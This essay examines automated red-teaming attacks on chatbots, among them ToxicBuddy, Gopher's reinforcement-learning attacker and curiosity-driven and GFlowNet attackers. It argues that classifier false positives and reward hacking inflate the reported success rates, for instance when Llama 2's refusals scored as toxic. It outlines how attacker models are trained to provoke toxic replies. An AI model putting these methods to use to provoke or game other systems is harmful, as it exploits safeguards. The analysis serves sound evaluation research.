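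Si and colleagues may therefore have run the safety classifier only on pairs that Perspective had already counted as successes. If so, its figures are the percentages of those successes that it confirmed. On BlenderBot-large, it would have confirmed 87% with the original triggers and 89% with the top clusters. On DialoGPT, it would have confirmed 45% with the original triggers but only 31% with the common openings. The contrast between the two chatbots would remain, but the classifier could not have found toxic replies that Perspective missed.

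### 92.9% agreement and 53% precision

Three of the paper's authors labelled 950 sentences, a mixture of chatbot inputs and replies, as toxic or non-toxic. Their agreement with one another was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63. The paper also gives a figure of 92.9%, which appears to be their agreement with Perspective. Measured against their majority vote, the three classifiers performed as follows:

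| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Toxic-BERT | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Safety classifier | 0.78 | 0.27 |

The paper gives the safety classifier's recall as 0.21 in its text and 0.27 in its table. The table is more likely to be right, because a recall of 0.27 gives an F1 score of 0.40, close to the reported 0.41, while 0.21 would give 0.33.

A classifier can agree with people 92.9% of the time and still be wrong about almost half of the texts it flags, provided that most texts are harmless. Perspective's agreement, precision and recall together determine the approximate number of sentences in each group:

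| | Authors: toxic | Authors: non-toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective: toxic | 47 | 41 | 88 |
| Perspective: non-toxic | 26 | 836 | 862 |
| Total | 73 | 877 | 950 |

Perspective and the authors both label 47 sentences toxic and 836 harmless, so they agree on 883 of the 950, or 92.9%. A classifier that never flagged anything would agree with the authors on 877, or 92.3%. The reconstructed table implies a correlation of 0.55 between the two sets of labels, and the paper reports 0.54, so the counts are probably close to the real ones.

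Si and colleagues cite Perspective's 96% agreement with Toxic-BERT in its favour, but that figure has the same weakness. Most of the sentences the two classifiers agree on are harmless, and both classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's labels.

The paper gives examples where Perspective and the authors disagreed. Perspective flagged the mild insult "it just makes you look silly", which the authors considered harmless. It did not flag a racist sentence that contained no rude words but implied that Black people are never successful, which the authors labelled toxic.

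Si and colleagues conclude that Perspective is "accurate enough for the sake of our evaluation". That is fair for their main claim, that harmless-looking triggers can provoke toxic replies from chatbots that weren't used to develop the attack. Even if half of the 8.27% on DialoGPT were false alarms, the remainder would far exceed the 0.23% for ordinary harmless prompts. The conclusion is much less convincing for the exact rates, or for differences of two or three points between versions of the attack. It also doesn't account for labelling errors in the training data. If Perspective's precision on the /pol/ replies was similar, nearly half of the examples used to train GPT-2 to provoke toxic replies had provoked harmless ones.

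### Correcting the DialoGPT rate

Precision and recall allow a simple correction. Multiplying the observed rate by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds the toxic replies that the classifier missed:

true rate ≈ observed rate × precision / recall

For the original triggers on DialoGPT, this gives

Perspective: 8.27% × 0.53 / 0.64 ≈ 6.8%

Safety classifier: 3.70% × 0.78 / 0.27 ≈ 10.7%

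Perspective's raw rate was more than twice the safety classifier's, but its corrected rate is the lower of the two. Perspective flags slightly more sentences than are toxic, so the correction lowers its rate a little. The safety classifier finds only about a quarter of the toxic sentences, so the correction nearly triples its rate. Given sampling error, the 95% range is roughly 5% to 9% for Perspective's corrected rate and 7% to 16% for the safety classifier's, so a true rate of 7% to 9% would be compatible with both.

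The same calculation gives inconsistent results for BlenderBot-large, correcting Perspective's 6.67% to 5.5% and the safety classifier's 5.80% to 16.8%. Both estimate the same quantity, and a threefold gap is too large for sampling error to explain. At least one classifier must have had different error rates on BlenderBot-large's replies than on the 950 sentences. The safety classifier's recall was probably well above 27% on these replies because their style closely resembled its training data. If it judged only the replies that Perspective had flagged, the correction doesn't apply to its figure.

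The weak point is the pooled sample of inputs and replies. Its size is consistent with 300 inputs (50 posts from each of the five forums, plus 50 ToxicBuddy triggers) and 650 replies (from two chatbots to each post and three chatbots to each trigger). If so, only 150 of the replies are responses to ToxicBuddy, and only 50 of those come from DialoGPT.

The flagged sentences, which determine precision, would be even less representative. Perspective flagged about 28% of all /pol/ posts and 13% to 18% of the Reddit posts, but a much smaller share of the chatbots' replies. If the sample had this design, about two-thirds of its flagged sentences would be inputs, and only about nine would be replies to ToxicBuddy. The precision of 0.53 would then mostly reflect Perspective's precision on forum posts.

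The epidemiologists' correction, which uses the false positive rate instead of precision, is more robust. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers. In the reconstructed counts, the false positive rate is 4.7% for Perspective and 0.6% for the safety classifier. The estimated true rate on DialoGPT is then 6.0% using Perspective and 11.6% using the safety classifier. On BlenderBot-medium, however, the estimate using Perspective is negative, because the observed rate of 3.27% is below the assumed 4.7%. The false positive rate from the pooled sample is evidently too high for that chatbot's replies.

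*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this correction becomes unstable when recall is close to the false positive rate. The safety classifier's recall is low, only 0.26 above its false positive rate, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate shifts the estimate by almost four points.

Using error rates measured on other material can even reverse the result. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues tested Perspective and the older safety classifier on 500 messages from adversarial conversations, over 40% of them unsafe. Perspective had 82% precision and 35% recall, and the safety classifier had 70% and 49%. With those figures, the simple correction gives about 20% for Perspective on DialoGPT and 5% for the safety classifier. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the texts and one of the classifiers differ from those in the ToxicBuddy experiment.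 *Catching One in Five* (2026), which applies a similar correction to an automated judge of AI agents, treats the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate at best when the error rates come from a different unit of text.

A better check would label a random sample of the replies to be judged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, which estimates the labelling model's error rates using examples from the same sampling process as the content it measures. For ToxicBuddy, people would need to label flagged and unflagged replies from each target chatbot, with a separate sample for each version of the attack.

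### The comparison with UAT-LM

Si and colleagues also tested UAT-LM, an earlier attack on DialoGPT whose search uses no toxicity classifier. UAT-LM never succeeded on BlenderBot-medium and succeeded 2.00% of the time on DialoGPT, while ToxicBuddy's original triggers succeeded 3.27% and 8.27% of the time, respectively. In the original UAT-LM experiment, human raters had put its success rate on DialoGPT at about 20%.

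The two UAT-LM results are not comparable because the set-ups differed. Mehrabi and colleagues delivered the attack on the third turn of a ten-turn conversation with the small version of DialoGPT. Si and colleagues attached the UAT-LM trigger to the start of a Reddit sentence and sent the combined text to the medium version as a single message.

The success rule also changed, to UAT-LM's disadvantage. Mehrabi and colleagues counted any toxic reply as a success and attributed part of UAT-LM's effectiveness to the toxicity of its triggers. The new rule also required the trigger to score below 0.5 on Perspective. UAT-LM's triggers averaged 0.303 and ToxicBuddy's averaged 0.223, so the rule probably excluded more of UAT-LM's. ToxicBuddy had learned from examples that met both requirements, and Perspective was the judge in both training and evaluation.

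The rule affects ToxicBuddy's lead over hand-written attacks in the same way. On BlenderBot-large, messages that crowdworkers wrote to goad chatbots succeeded 3.50% of the time, about half of ToxicBuddy's 6.67%. Yet the replies to the crowdworkers' messages had a higher average toxicity score, 0.206 against 0.180. ToxicBuddy was better at drawing toxic replies with messages that pass the Perspective filter, but the experiment does not show that it was better at provoking toxicity in general. Unlike UAT-LM, ToxicBuddy needs no access to the target chatbot's internals, an advantage that does not depend on the success rule.

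The UAT-LM test may also have been very small. The Reddit set from the original experiment contained 50 sentences. If Si and colleagues used each sentence once, 2.00% is a single success, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from almost zero to about 11%, which includes ToxicBuddy's 8.27%. On BlenderBot-medium, no successes in 50 attempts would be compatible with a true rate as high as 7%, more than double ToxicBuddy's rate on that model.

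## Attackers trained on a classifier's score

Unlike ToxicBuddy's training, reinforcement learning rewards the attack model for triggers that draw replies the classifier scores highly, so the model learns to write more triggers like them. In the fully circular design, the same classifier also judges the finished attack, which leaves the most room for reward hacking.

### Offensive replies from Gopher

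*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this design at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before hostile users do. The target was a chatbot version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. A second copy of Gopher wrote the triggers, which were questions that could open a conversation.

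The judge was a dialogue safety classifier, a smaller Gopher model that the team had fine-tuned on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations. It scored each reply together with the question and flagged scores of 0.5 or higher. The team had found Perspective API inaccurate for this purpose because it doesn't take earlier turns into account.

The researchers compared four ways of writing questions:

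- Zero-shot generation used no scores. Gopher continued a numbered list headed "List of questions to ask someone".
- Few-shot generation added five earlier questions to the prompt, favouring those whose replies had scored high.
- Supervised learning fine-tuned Gopher on the questions that had drawn flagged replies, much as ToxicBuddy did.
- Reinforcement learning continued from the supervised model and rewarded it for the score of each reply. A penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from the supervised model's way of writing.

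| Source of questions | Replies flagged as offensive |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% |
| Crowdworkers trying to provoke a chatbot | 11.7% |

For a reply with score *s*, the reward was

reward = −log(1 − s)

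This formula favours replies that the classifier scores close to 1. Raising a score from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much reward as raising it from 0 to 0.9, so training kept pushing scores well beyond the 0.5 threshold.

The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of the questions from the attacker with the weak penalty, most of which asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. In the zero-shot experiment, the classifier had flagged 46.3% of the replies that mentioned "invisibility". One of these said that the chatbot could "get away with all sorts of stuff", and another that it could spy on people. Such replies are somewhat disreputable, but many readers wouldn't call them offensive. Since most of the attacker's questions were variants of the same one, the 42.3% largely measures how the classifier treats answers to that question.

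Many of the other flagged replies were clearly offensive. The highest-scoring ones included several plain insults to the user or to people in general, but also a reply that the world would be better off if someone had killed Hitler as a baby.

Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier may produce many false positives, and that one should then use it only to find candidates for people or other classifiers to check. But their headline figures count every flagged reply. The zero-shot questions drew 18,444 flagged replies out of 500,000. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, about 5,000 of the 18,444 are mistakes, and at 2%, nearly 10,000 are.

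The researchers found that the classifier had learned to rely on a message's position in the conversation. When they used it to score the attacker's questions, it flagged 3.5 times as many questions as replies. In the training conversations, the crowdworker always spoke first, so messages in odd-numbered positions were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive. Putting "Hello" before each question moved the question to an even position and cut the share of flagged questions by a factor of 3.5. The researchers corrected this error, which affected only the questions' scores. It still shows how much a score can depend on something unrelated to a message's content.

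The classifier may also be less of an improvement than its F1 score suggests. It scored 87.5, against 80.8 for the classifier of Xu and colleagues, but its accuracy was slightly lower (84.5% against 85.1%). At 84.5% accuracy, an F1 of 87.5 means that about 54% of the test messages belong to the class being scored and were correctly identified. Only about 40% of the messages in the dataset are offensive, so 87.5 is probably the F1 score for safe messages. The score for offensive messages would then be about 80, no better than the older classifier's.

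### A search that defines success by the classifier

Reinforcement learning needs a great many replies from the target. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to find triggers with fewer attempts. They sent the target a random sample from a large pool of ready-made messages and recorded the classifier's scores for the replies. A statistical model then estimated the score each remaining message's reply would get and how uncertain that estimate was. They used these estimates to choose the next batch of messages, penalizing those too similar to earlier successes, and updated the model after each batch. One version also replaced individual words in the messages.

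Lee and colleagues formally define a reply as offensive if the classifier scores it above 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. A "positive test case" is any trigger that draws such a reply. False positives are impossible under this definition, but the researchers acknowledge them in their limitations section and suggest addressing them with a higher threshold or human ratings.

In one experiment, the researchers sent 20,000 messages to a three-billion-parameter BlenderBot model, using the dialogue safety classifier as both the attack objective and the judge of success. Messages picked at random from a pool of one million succeeded 0.8% of the time. The search succeeded 10.3% of the time without word replacement, and the best version with word replacement succeeded 41.2% of the time.

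False positives could still be a major factor, even though the classifier can hardly have wrongly flagged more than 0.8% of ordinary replies, because the search favors messages whose replies the classifier flags, correctly or not. If only 0.4% of the messages in the pool draw a harmless reply that the classifier flags, the pool contains 4,000 such messages, enough to fill a fifth of the 20,000 attempts if the search finds them.

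The classifier also scored the trigger together with the reply, so the attacker controlled part of the scored text. An offensive trigger could raise the score by provoking an offensive reply or by making a harmless one look worse. When Lee and colleagues allowed only triggers the classifier labeled safe, the best success rate fell from 41.2% to 15.6%. That is still far above the 0.6% for random safe messages, so offensive triggers can't account for the whole effect.

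### How selection multiplies false positives

The simplest form of selection is to collect several replies and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless replies and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* harmless replies passes as toxic is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If *f* is 4%, at least one of ten harmless replies passes 33.5% of the time. An attacker who gets ten attempts at each target and reports only the highest-scoring reply would therefore have a success rate of about a third without provoking a toxic reply. Some attacks on current models similarly try many variants of a request until one passes.

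A more accurate classifier delays the problem but doesn't remove it. In the ToxicBuddy experiments, Perspective flagged about 0.2% of DialoGPT's replies to harmless prompts. The table compares a false positive rate of that size with one of 4%:

| Harmless replies to choose from | 4% wrongly flagged | 0.2% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 33.5% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 98.3% | 18.1% |
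| 1,000 | almost 100% | 86.5% |

Replies to the same trigger tend to be similar, so the classifier's mistakes about them are not fully independent, and the real figures for repeated attempts with one trigger would be lower. But this similarity helps a trained attacker. If the classifier misjudges one reply to a question, it will probably misjudge the next, so the attacker can keep asking that question.

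Suppose, for example, that the target never says anything toxic, but the classifier wrongly flags 50% of its replies on one unusual topic and 2% on everything else. An untrained attacker raises the unusual topic 4% of the time, so its apparent success rate is about 4%. If training teaches it to raise that topic every time, the rate rises to 50%, although neither the target nor the classifier has changed.

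How far the attacker moves towards the unusual topic depends on the penalty for drifting from its original way of writing. Researchers usually measure this drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the more two probability distributions differ. If β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal attacker under such an objective chooses a trigger *x* with probability proportional to

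original probability of x × exp(average reward of x / β)

Suppose that the reward is 1 for a flagged reply and 0 otherwise. In the example, the ideal attacker would then behave as follows:

| Penalty weight β | Share of triggers on the unusual topic | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 42% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 50% |

Real training only approximates this ideal, but in the Gopher experiment a weaker penalty had the expected effect, tripling the rate of flagged replies and making the questions much more alike. Stronger selection had a similar effect even without reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues repeated the few-shot method with a smaller Gopher as the attacker and varied how strongly it favoured high-scoring examples. At the weakest setting, a question whose reply had scored 0.9 was about twice as likely to be used as an example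 as one whose reply had scored 0.1, and at the next setting it was about 3,000 times as likely. The rate of flagged replies rose from 5.4% at the weakest setting to 13.4% at the strongest.

Most of the successes may still be real. Training finds real weaknesses in the target the same way it finds errors in the classifier, and a better attacker would also have a higher success rate. But the reward rises in both cases, so the reward alone can't be used to tell which one occurred.

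### Polite answers that scored 0.99

Repetitive attackers, such as the one that kept asking about invisibility, miss many of a target's weaknesses. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) therefore rewarded their attacker for novelty as well as toxicity. A trigger received a higher reward if it shared few word sequences with earlier triggers and differed from them in meaning. Another term in the reward encouraged randomness, and in experiments on targets that follow instructions, a penalty discouraged gibberish.

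The attacker was a GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. In the main experiments, its toxicity reward was the score that a RoBERTa-based hate-speech classifier gave the target's reply. The paper's measure of success, which it calls "quality", was the percentage of replies that the same classifier scored at or above a given threshold. Hong and colleagues calculated it over all the triggers the attacker produced during training, with no separate test at the end. The penalty weight β was only 0.001, so the attacker could move far from ordinary text.

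They plotted the results across all thresholds instead of choosing one arbitrarily. This helps with borderline errors but not with confident ones. Rewarding an attacker for high scores favors harmless replies that score 0.99 over those that score 0.6, so the higher threshold proposed in the Bayesian study would give less protection here than it would on ordinary replies.

The researchers then attacked the chat version of Llama 2, a Meta model trained to avoid toxic replies. They switched to a classifier trained on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about groups of people, many of them subtly hateful. Meta had used the same classifier and found no toxic replies to ToxiGen's own prompts. With their attack, the researchers found 196 triggers that led to replies the classifier labeled toxic.

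The paper includes more than a dozen of these exchanges. In one, the attacker asks how to find out whether a cat is a good friend. Llama 2 thanks the user and answers that cats can't be friends with humans because they are not sentient. The classifier scored this reply 0.99. A reply that dogs and cats can't live in the same house scored 0.91, and one that becoming a doctor is not realistic for a language model scored 0.94. These answers are false, confused or unhelpful, but they aren't toxic in any ordinary sense.

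A few examples are more debatable. One reply, which scored 0.88, says that a Chinese cook has no "personal life or experiences", and this could well offend someone. Another says that children can't provide any form of support. Even these read more like failed attempts to correct a strange question than like abuse.

Llama 2 was instructed to point out when a question makes no sense instead of answering it, which may explain the pattern. The attacker's slightly incoherent questions drew replies of the form "X are not capable of Y", where X was cats, dogs or children. The classifier was trained to detect subtle hatred, so its training data will have included many demeaning generalisations about human groups with the same structure. It may have reacted to that structure even when the reply was about cats.

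It is also unclear how many of the 196 successes a human would confirm. If the attack on Llama 2 used 40,000 triggers, as the earlier experiments of this kind did, its success rate was about 0.5%. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.5% would be enough to produce all 196.

Hong and colleagues compared the attack with a small human trial. Sixteen participants made 100 attempts to provoke Llama 2, and none drew a reply that scored above 0.5. The researchers took this as a sign that automatic red teaming is strong. But an attack with a 0.5% success rate would have about a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so the trial was too small to distinguish the human attempts from such an attack. People trying to provoke abuse are also unlikely to ask about cats, so they would rarely come across this kind of false positive.

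The results on Dolly, an open model with weaker safeguards, are more convincing. Some of the published replies make openly racist claims about Black people or describe sexual violence. But the classifier also gave scores above 0.5 to much milder replies, including one that stated an anatomical difference between men and women and one that explained the meaning of an ethnic slur. Dolly evidently did produce toxic text under attack, but a count of all flagged replies includes these milder ones too.

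### Checking the rewards against GPT-4

Hong and colleagues tested in two ways whether their attacker had overfitted to its classifier. In the first test, they compared the RoBERTa classifier's scores for Dolly's replies with those of two other classifiers. The correlation was 0.95 with a Detoxify model and 0.92 with the ToxiGen classifier, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly. They concluded that the attacker had not overfitted to a single classifier.

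These correlations are good evidence against an error peculiar to RoBERTa, but not against errors the classifiers share. Agreement with the ToxiGen classifier is not very reassuring, because that classifier gave the reply about cats a score of 0.99. The comparison also covered all of Dolly's replies, including those to attackers without any reinforcement learning, so the classifiers could agree closely overall while both misjudging the replies with the highest rewards. It didn't cover the strange answers from Llama 2.

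For the second test, GPT-4 served as a held-out judge and labelled 3,000 replies from each attack method as toxic or not. Treating its labels as correct, the researchers reported a precision of 0.71, a recall of 0.94 and an F1 score of 0.81, and described the two judges as highly aligned. The paper also gives the percentage of replies in each combination of labels:

| | RoBERTa: toxic | RoBERTa: not toxic |
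|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: toxic | 23.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4: not toxic | 20.9% | 52.0% |

These percentages do not match the reported precision and recall for toxic replies. RoBERTa flagged 44.5% of the replies, and GPT-4 agreed about 23.6%, which gives

precision = 23.6 / (23.6 + 20.9) ≈ 53%

recall = 23.6 / (23.6 + 3.6) ≈ 87%

The F1 score for toxic replies is therefore about 0.66. The published 0.81 is the F1 score for replies that are *not* toxic. The published precision and recall are also for non-toxic replies, but they are swapped. The table gives a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.71 for that class.

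If the table's labels are right, the researchers swapped precision and recall. In that case, nearly half of the replies counted as successes were harmless according to GPT-4, and the attack's success rate was 44.5% when judged by RoBERTa, about 1.6 times the 27.2% when judged by GPT-4. If the table's labels are reversed, precision for toxic replies is 87% and recall is 53%, which would mean that RoBERTa missed many toxic replies and the reported success rates are too low.

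Both readings are plausible. An attacker trained on RoBERTa's scores should produce replies whose toxicity RoBERTa overrates, which fits the table as labelled. But GPT-4's instructions defined toxicity very broadly, including anything sexual, scary or impolite that could make someone uncomfortable. A judge following that definition might well flag more replies than a hate-speech classifier would, which would fit the reversed labels. Under either reading, the two judges agreed on only about three-quarters of the replies, so the comparison doesn't support the claim that they are nearly interchangeable.

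### Refusals counted as successes

In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) later exposed the weakness of the same RoBERTa classifier more directly. They again wanted to find many different attacks, so they trained attackers with a GFlowNet, which samples triggers in proportion to their reward instead of concentrating on the best one. The reward combined the toxicity score of the target's replies with the trigger's probability under an ordinary language model, which favoured natural wording.

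The method samples triggers in proportion to their reward instead of maximising it, but it still strongly favours high scores because it first raises the toxicity score to the tenth power. Between two equally natural triggers, the attacker would choose one whose replies scored 0.9 about 350 times as often as one whose replies scored 0.5. The researchers noted that putting even more weight on the score would probably lead the attacker to "potentially spurious modes of the toxicity classifier", meaning kinds of text that score high for the wrong reasons.

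When the reward was the RoBERTa classifier's score of Llama 2's replies, the attacker learned to write requests for ways to poison, torture or exterminate invented groups of people. Llama 2 refused. All four published replies state that it can't fulfil the request, and most name the harm it won't help with. The RoBERTa classifier scored these refusals from 0.72 to 0.96. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that evaluates the request and reply together, scored the same exchanges from 0.00 to 0.02.

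A refusal that names the harm contains the same violent words as a reply that endorses it, and the classifier evidently gave those words more weight than the refusal itself. The attacker could therefore earn a high reward by triggering Llama 2's safeguards instead of overcoming them, which Lee and colleagues call reward hacking. They report that two other training methods, including the novelty method of Hong and colleagues, had the same problem with this classifier on both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from the GFlowNet training.

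They replaced the RoBERTa classifier with Llama Guard for all targets with safety training. This removed the known failure, but Llama Guard now both supplied the reward and judged success. Comparison with a second classifier had exposed the RoBERTa classifier's mistakes, but the main experiments no longer had a second classifier to compare with Llama Guard.

With Llama Guard as both objective and judge, the full method reached a success rate of 85% on a small version of Gemma. The researchers then sent the same triggers to ten other models, with success rates from 23% to 77%. Triggers trained against Llama 2 also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o 65% of the time. These tests are good evidence that the attack did not depend on the quirks of one target. But success on new targets doesn't show that a different judge would give the same verdicts, because if Llama Guard misjudges a certain kind of reply,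 it can make the same mistake for every model that gives such replies.

One result does count in Llama Guard's favour. A simpler reinforcement learning attacker, with no reward for variety, ended up producing almost identical triggers. They succeeded 98% of the time on Gemma and 91% on Mistral, but never on the other nine targets. If Llama Guard, which reads both the trigger and the reply, had flagged these exchanges because of the trigger alone, it would have flagged them for every target.

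When the GFlowNet researchers trained the novelty method with Llama Guard's scores as the reward, none of the 10,000 triggers they sampled against Llama 2 scored above 0.2. The original version had found 196 successes with the ToxiGen classifier. This suggests that the method's earlier success against Llama 2 depended heavily on which classifier supplied the scores. It isn't a direct test of those 196 successes, because an attacker that almost never receives a reward has little to learn from.

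### Classifiers built for the task

Replacing one ready-made classifier with another gives the attacker a different set of mistakes to exploit. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) instead proposed building a classifier for each target. The red team samples a wide variety of the target's outputs, labels them, trains a classifier on the labels, and then trains an attacker on that classifier's scores. They argued that a ready-made classifier has limited value for red teaming because a developer who has one can use it to filter the model's outputs.

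In their first experiment, the team tried to elicit toxic text from a large version of GPT-2. To save human labour, they used an existing toxicity classifier to label the 80,000 sampled sentences, then trained five new classifiers to imitate it. The new classifiers supplied the reward and the original one judged the results. The share of toxic outputs rose from less than 1% to 31%.

This setup is close to the fully circular design. The judge never scored the attacker's triggers or the resulting outputs during training, but the reward came from classifiers trained to reproduce the judge's labels, including its mistakes. They matched the judge on more than 99% of non-toxic sentences and 76% of toxic ones, so outputs that earned a high reward could still be judged non-toxic. The judge also used an unusually low threshold of 0.1, so many of the outputs that make up the 31% might not count as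 toxic at the more common threshold of 0.5.

The second experiment was about false statements rather than toxicity, but it tested the same mechanism with human labels. Casper and colleagues wanted GPT-3 to make claims that are false by common knowledge. They trained one set of classifiers on CREAK, an existing collection of about 11,500 true and false claims. For another, they had people label 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements as true, false or neither. They then trained attackers on each set's scores:

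| Classifiers that supplied the reward | Outputs classed as false before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CREAK | 61% | 95% |
| Trained on labelled GPT-3 statements | 30% | 74% |

The attack on the CREAK classifiers had the better scores, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found no apparent tendency to be untrue. The attacker had learned to elicit toxic text and descriptions of violence that made no claim. The CREAK classifiers had only the labels "true" and "false", and they labeled such text "false". This mistake had little effect on ordinary claims because every text in CREAK was a claim.

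The classifiers trained on GPT-3's own statements had a third label for such cases. The attacker trained on their scores elicited statements about American politics, many of which resembled misinformation. The researchers concluded that labeling the target's own outputs made the reward harder to exploit. When they replaced the human labels with labels from ChatGPT, the classifiers were again easy to fool.

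The 74% success rate needs an independent check, because the classifiers that supplied the reward also judged success. In an earlier test, they had correctly identified only 44% of the false statements. Their training data contained hardly any political claims, and none of the statements labelled false mentioned Republicans, a frequent subject of the attacks. Casper and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the classifiers had generalised to a new subject. But attackers also tend to find classifier errors in areas that the training data doesn't cover, and several of the published outputs are too garbled to be either true or false. The custom classifiers clearly avoided the worst failure of the CREAK classifiers, but it is unknown how many of their classifications were right.

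### Using training scores as results

Later research on trained attackers has focused more on variety than on the judge. *DiveR-CT* (2024), for example, argues that strictly maximising unsafe scores sacrifices diversity, and relaxes that objective to put more weight on novelty. This should reduce the pressure to find replies with extreme scores, but it does not correct the classifier's mistakes.

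In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a common benchmark for five such methods, including *DiveR-CT* and the novelty method of Hong and colleagues. They criticised earlier evaluations for using novelty scores recorded during training, which were out of date by the end, for counting gibberish triggers as successes, and for having no single number that combined toxicity with variety. Their benchmark recalculates the variety of each trigger after training and excludes gibberish. However, it reuses the toxicity scores that a hate-speech detector gave during training, which were also the attacker's reward.

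A ranking based on those scores may therefore favour the method best at exploiting the detector. Because the benchmark stores every trigger and reply, a second classifier could rescore them without rerunning the attacks. Having people label a random sample of 200 flagged replies from each method would also estimate the detector's precision on that method to within about 7 percentage points.

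## Where human raters disagree with the classifier

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to stop a DeepMind language model from writing toxic text. They measured toxicity with Perspective API and then asked people to rate the outputs. The model did become less toxic by the human ratings, but after the strongest detoxification treatments, raters judged most of the outputs that still had high toxicity scores to be harmless.

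### Pushing the score down

The model had 1.4 billion parameters and had learned from C4, a large collection of web text. Welbl and colleagues tried three methods, alone and in combination:

- A training filter removed documents that Perspective scored above a limit. The strictest limit, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents.
- An output filter generated up to four continuations of a prompt and returned the first that a separate BERT classifier scored below 0.01. If none did, it returned the lowest-scoring one.
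- PPLM, an existing technique, adjusted the model's internal state as it wrote, steering it away from text that a small built-in classifier rated as toxic.

For each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, they generated 25 continuations and checked whether Perspective scored at least one above 0.5:

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
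| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% |
| Both filters and PPLM | 8% | 1% |

The lowest rates leave almost no room to measure further progress. If Perspective wrongly flagged one harmless continuation in 2,500, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still score about 1%.

The researchers took 300 continuations from each version of the model, and at least three annotators rated each one. The annotators saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to its toxicity. High classifier scores had become rare, so the researchers included more high-scoring continuations and reweighted the ratings to compensate.

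The average human rating and the average Perspective score fell roughly together, but Perspective was much less reliable for individual outputs. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.49 for the standard model, 0.30 with the strictest training filter and 0.17 with both filters. Adding PPLM to both filters raised it back to 0.49, so agreement did not always fall as more methods were added. However, only three continuations from that combination scored 0.75 or above, too few to say much about high scores.

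With both filters in place, Perspective's false positives included a beer-tasting note, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons, which scored 0.95. Five of the seven examples in one of the paper's tables contain a word, such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", that begins with the same letters as an ethnic slur, and Perspective may have reacted to those letters. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's outputs that scored above 0.5, but in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. One of the researchers read 50 such outputs and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

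### Why agreement weakens in both directions

Much of this would happen even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same, because precision falls as toxic text becomes rarer. A classifier that is usually right when it flags the standard model's outputs can be wrong about most of the outputs it flags after detoxification.

The filters also change which errors remain. The output filter removes text that BERT rates as toxic, so what Perspective still flags is mostly text on which the two classifiers disagree. This may be why the output filter alone lowered Perspective's correlation with the human ratings from 0.49 to 0.35, while BERT's rose from 0.59 to 0.62. Optimising against a classifier therefore doesn't always reduce that classifier's correlation the most. It did with the strictest training filter, which relied on Perspective and lowered Perspective's correlation by 0.19 but BERT's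 by only 0.05.

The detoxification finding that most high-scoring outputs were harmless can't be used as an estimate for attacks. An attacker trained to raise the score is rewarded when the classifier mistakes harmless replies for toxic ones, so it may learn to provoke more of them. Detoxification leaves some of these errors behind, but the errors that improve its results are toxic outputs with low scores. It also makes toxic text rarer, which lowers precision, while a successful attack makes toxic text more common, which raises precision unless the attack exploits false positives. In both cases, optimisation changes the mix of texts, so a precision measured beforehand no longer applies.

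### When "I agree" is the harmful reply

Some of the disagreement arises because annotators were told to consider the prompt when rating a continuation, whereas Perspective scored the continuation alone. The annotators' instructions gave the example of a sentence saying that poor people don't deserve to live "in nice houses". They were to rate those last three words as toxic because they complete an insult, although the words are harmless by themselves.

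A chatbot's reply can also be toxic because of what it agrees with. Suppose a user writes that the families from the next valley are all thieves and should be kept out of the local school, and the chatbot replies "I agree." Perspective receives only those two words and might score them 0.02, so with a threshold of 0.5, the attempt counts as a failure. If another user writes that the library should open on Sundays and gets the same reply, the score is again 0.02, this time correctly. No threshold can separate the two replies, because the classifier's input is identical.

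A classifier that was given the user's message along with the reply would also have to learn how the two relate. If it only reacted to an insult in the message, it would give high scores to both "I agree" and "I disagree."

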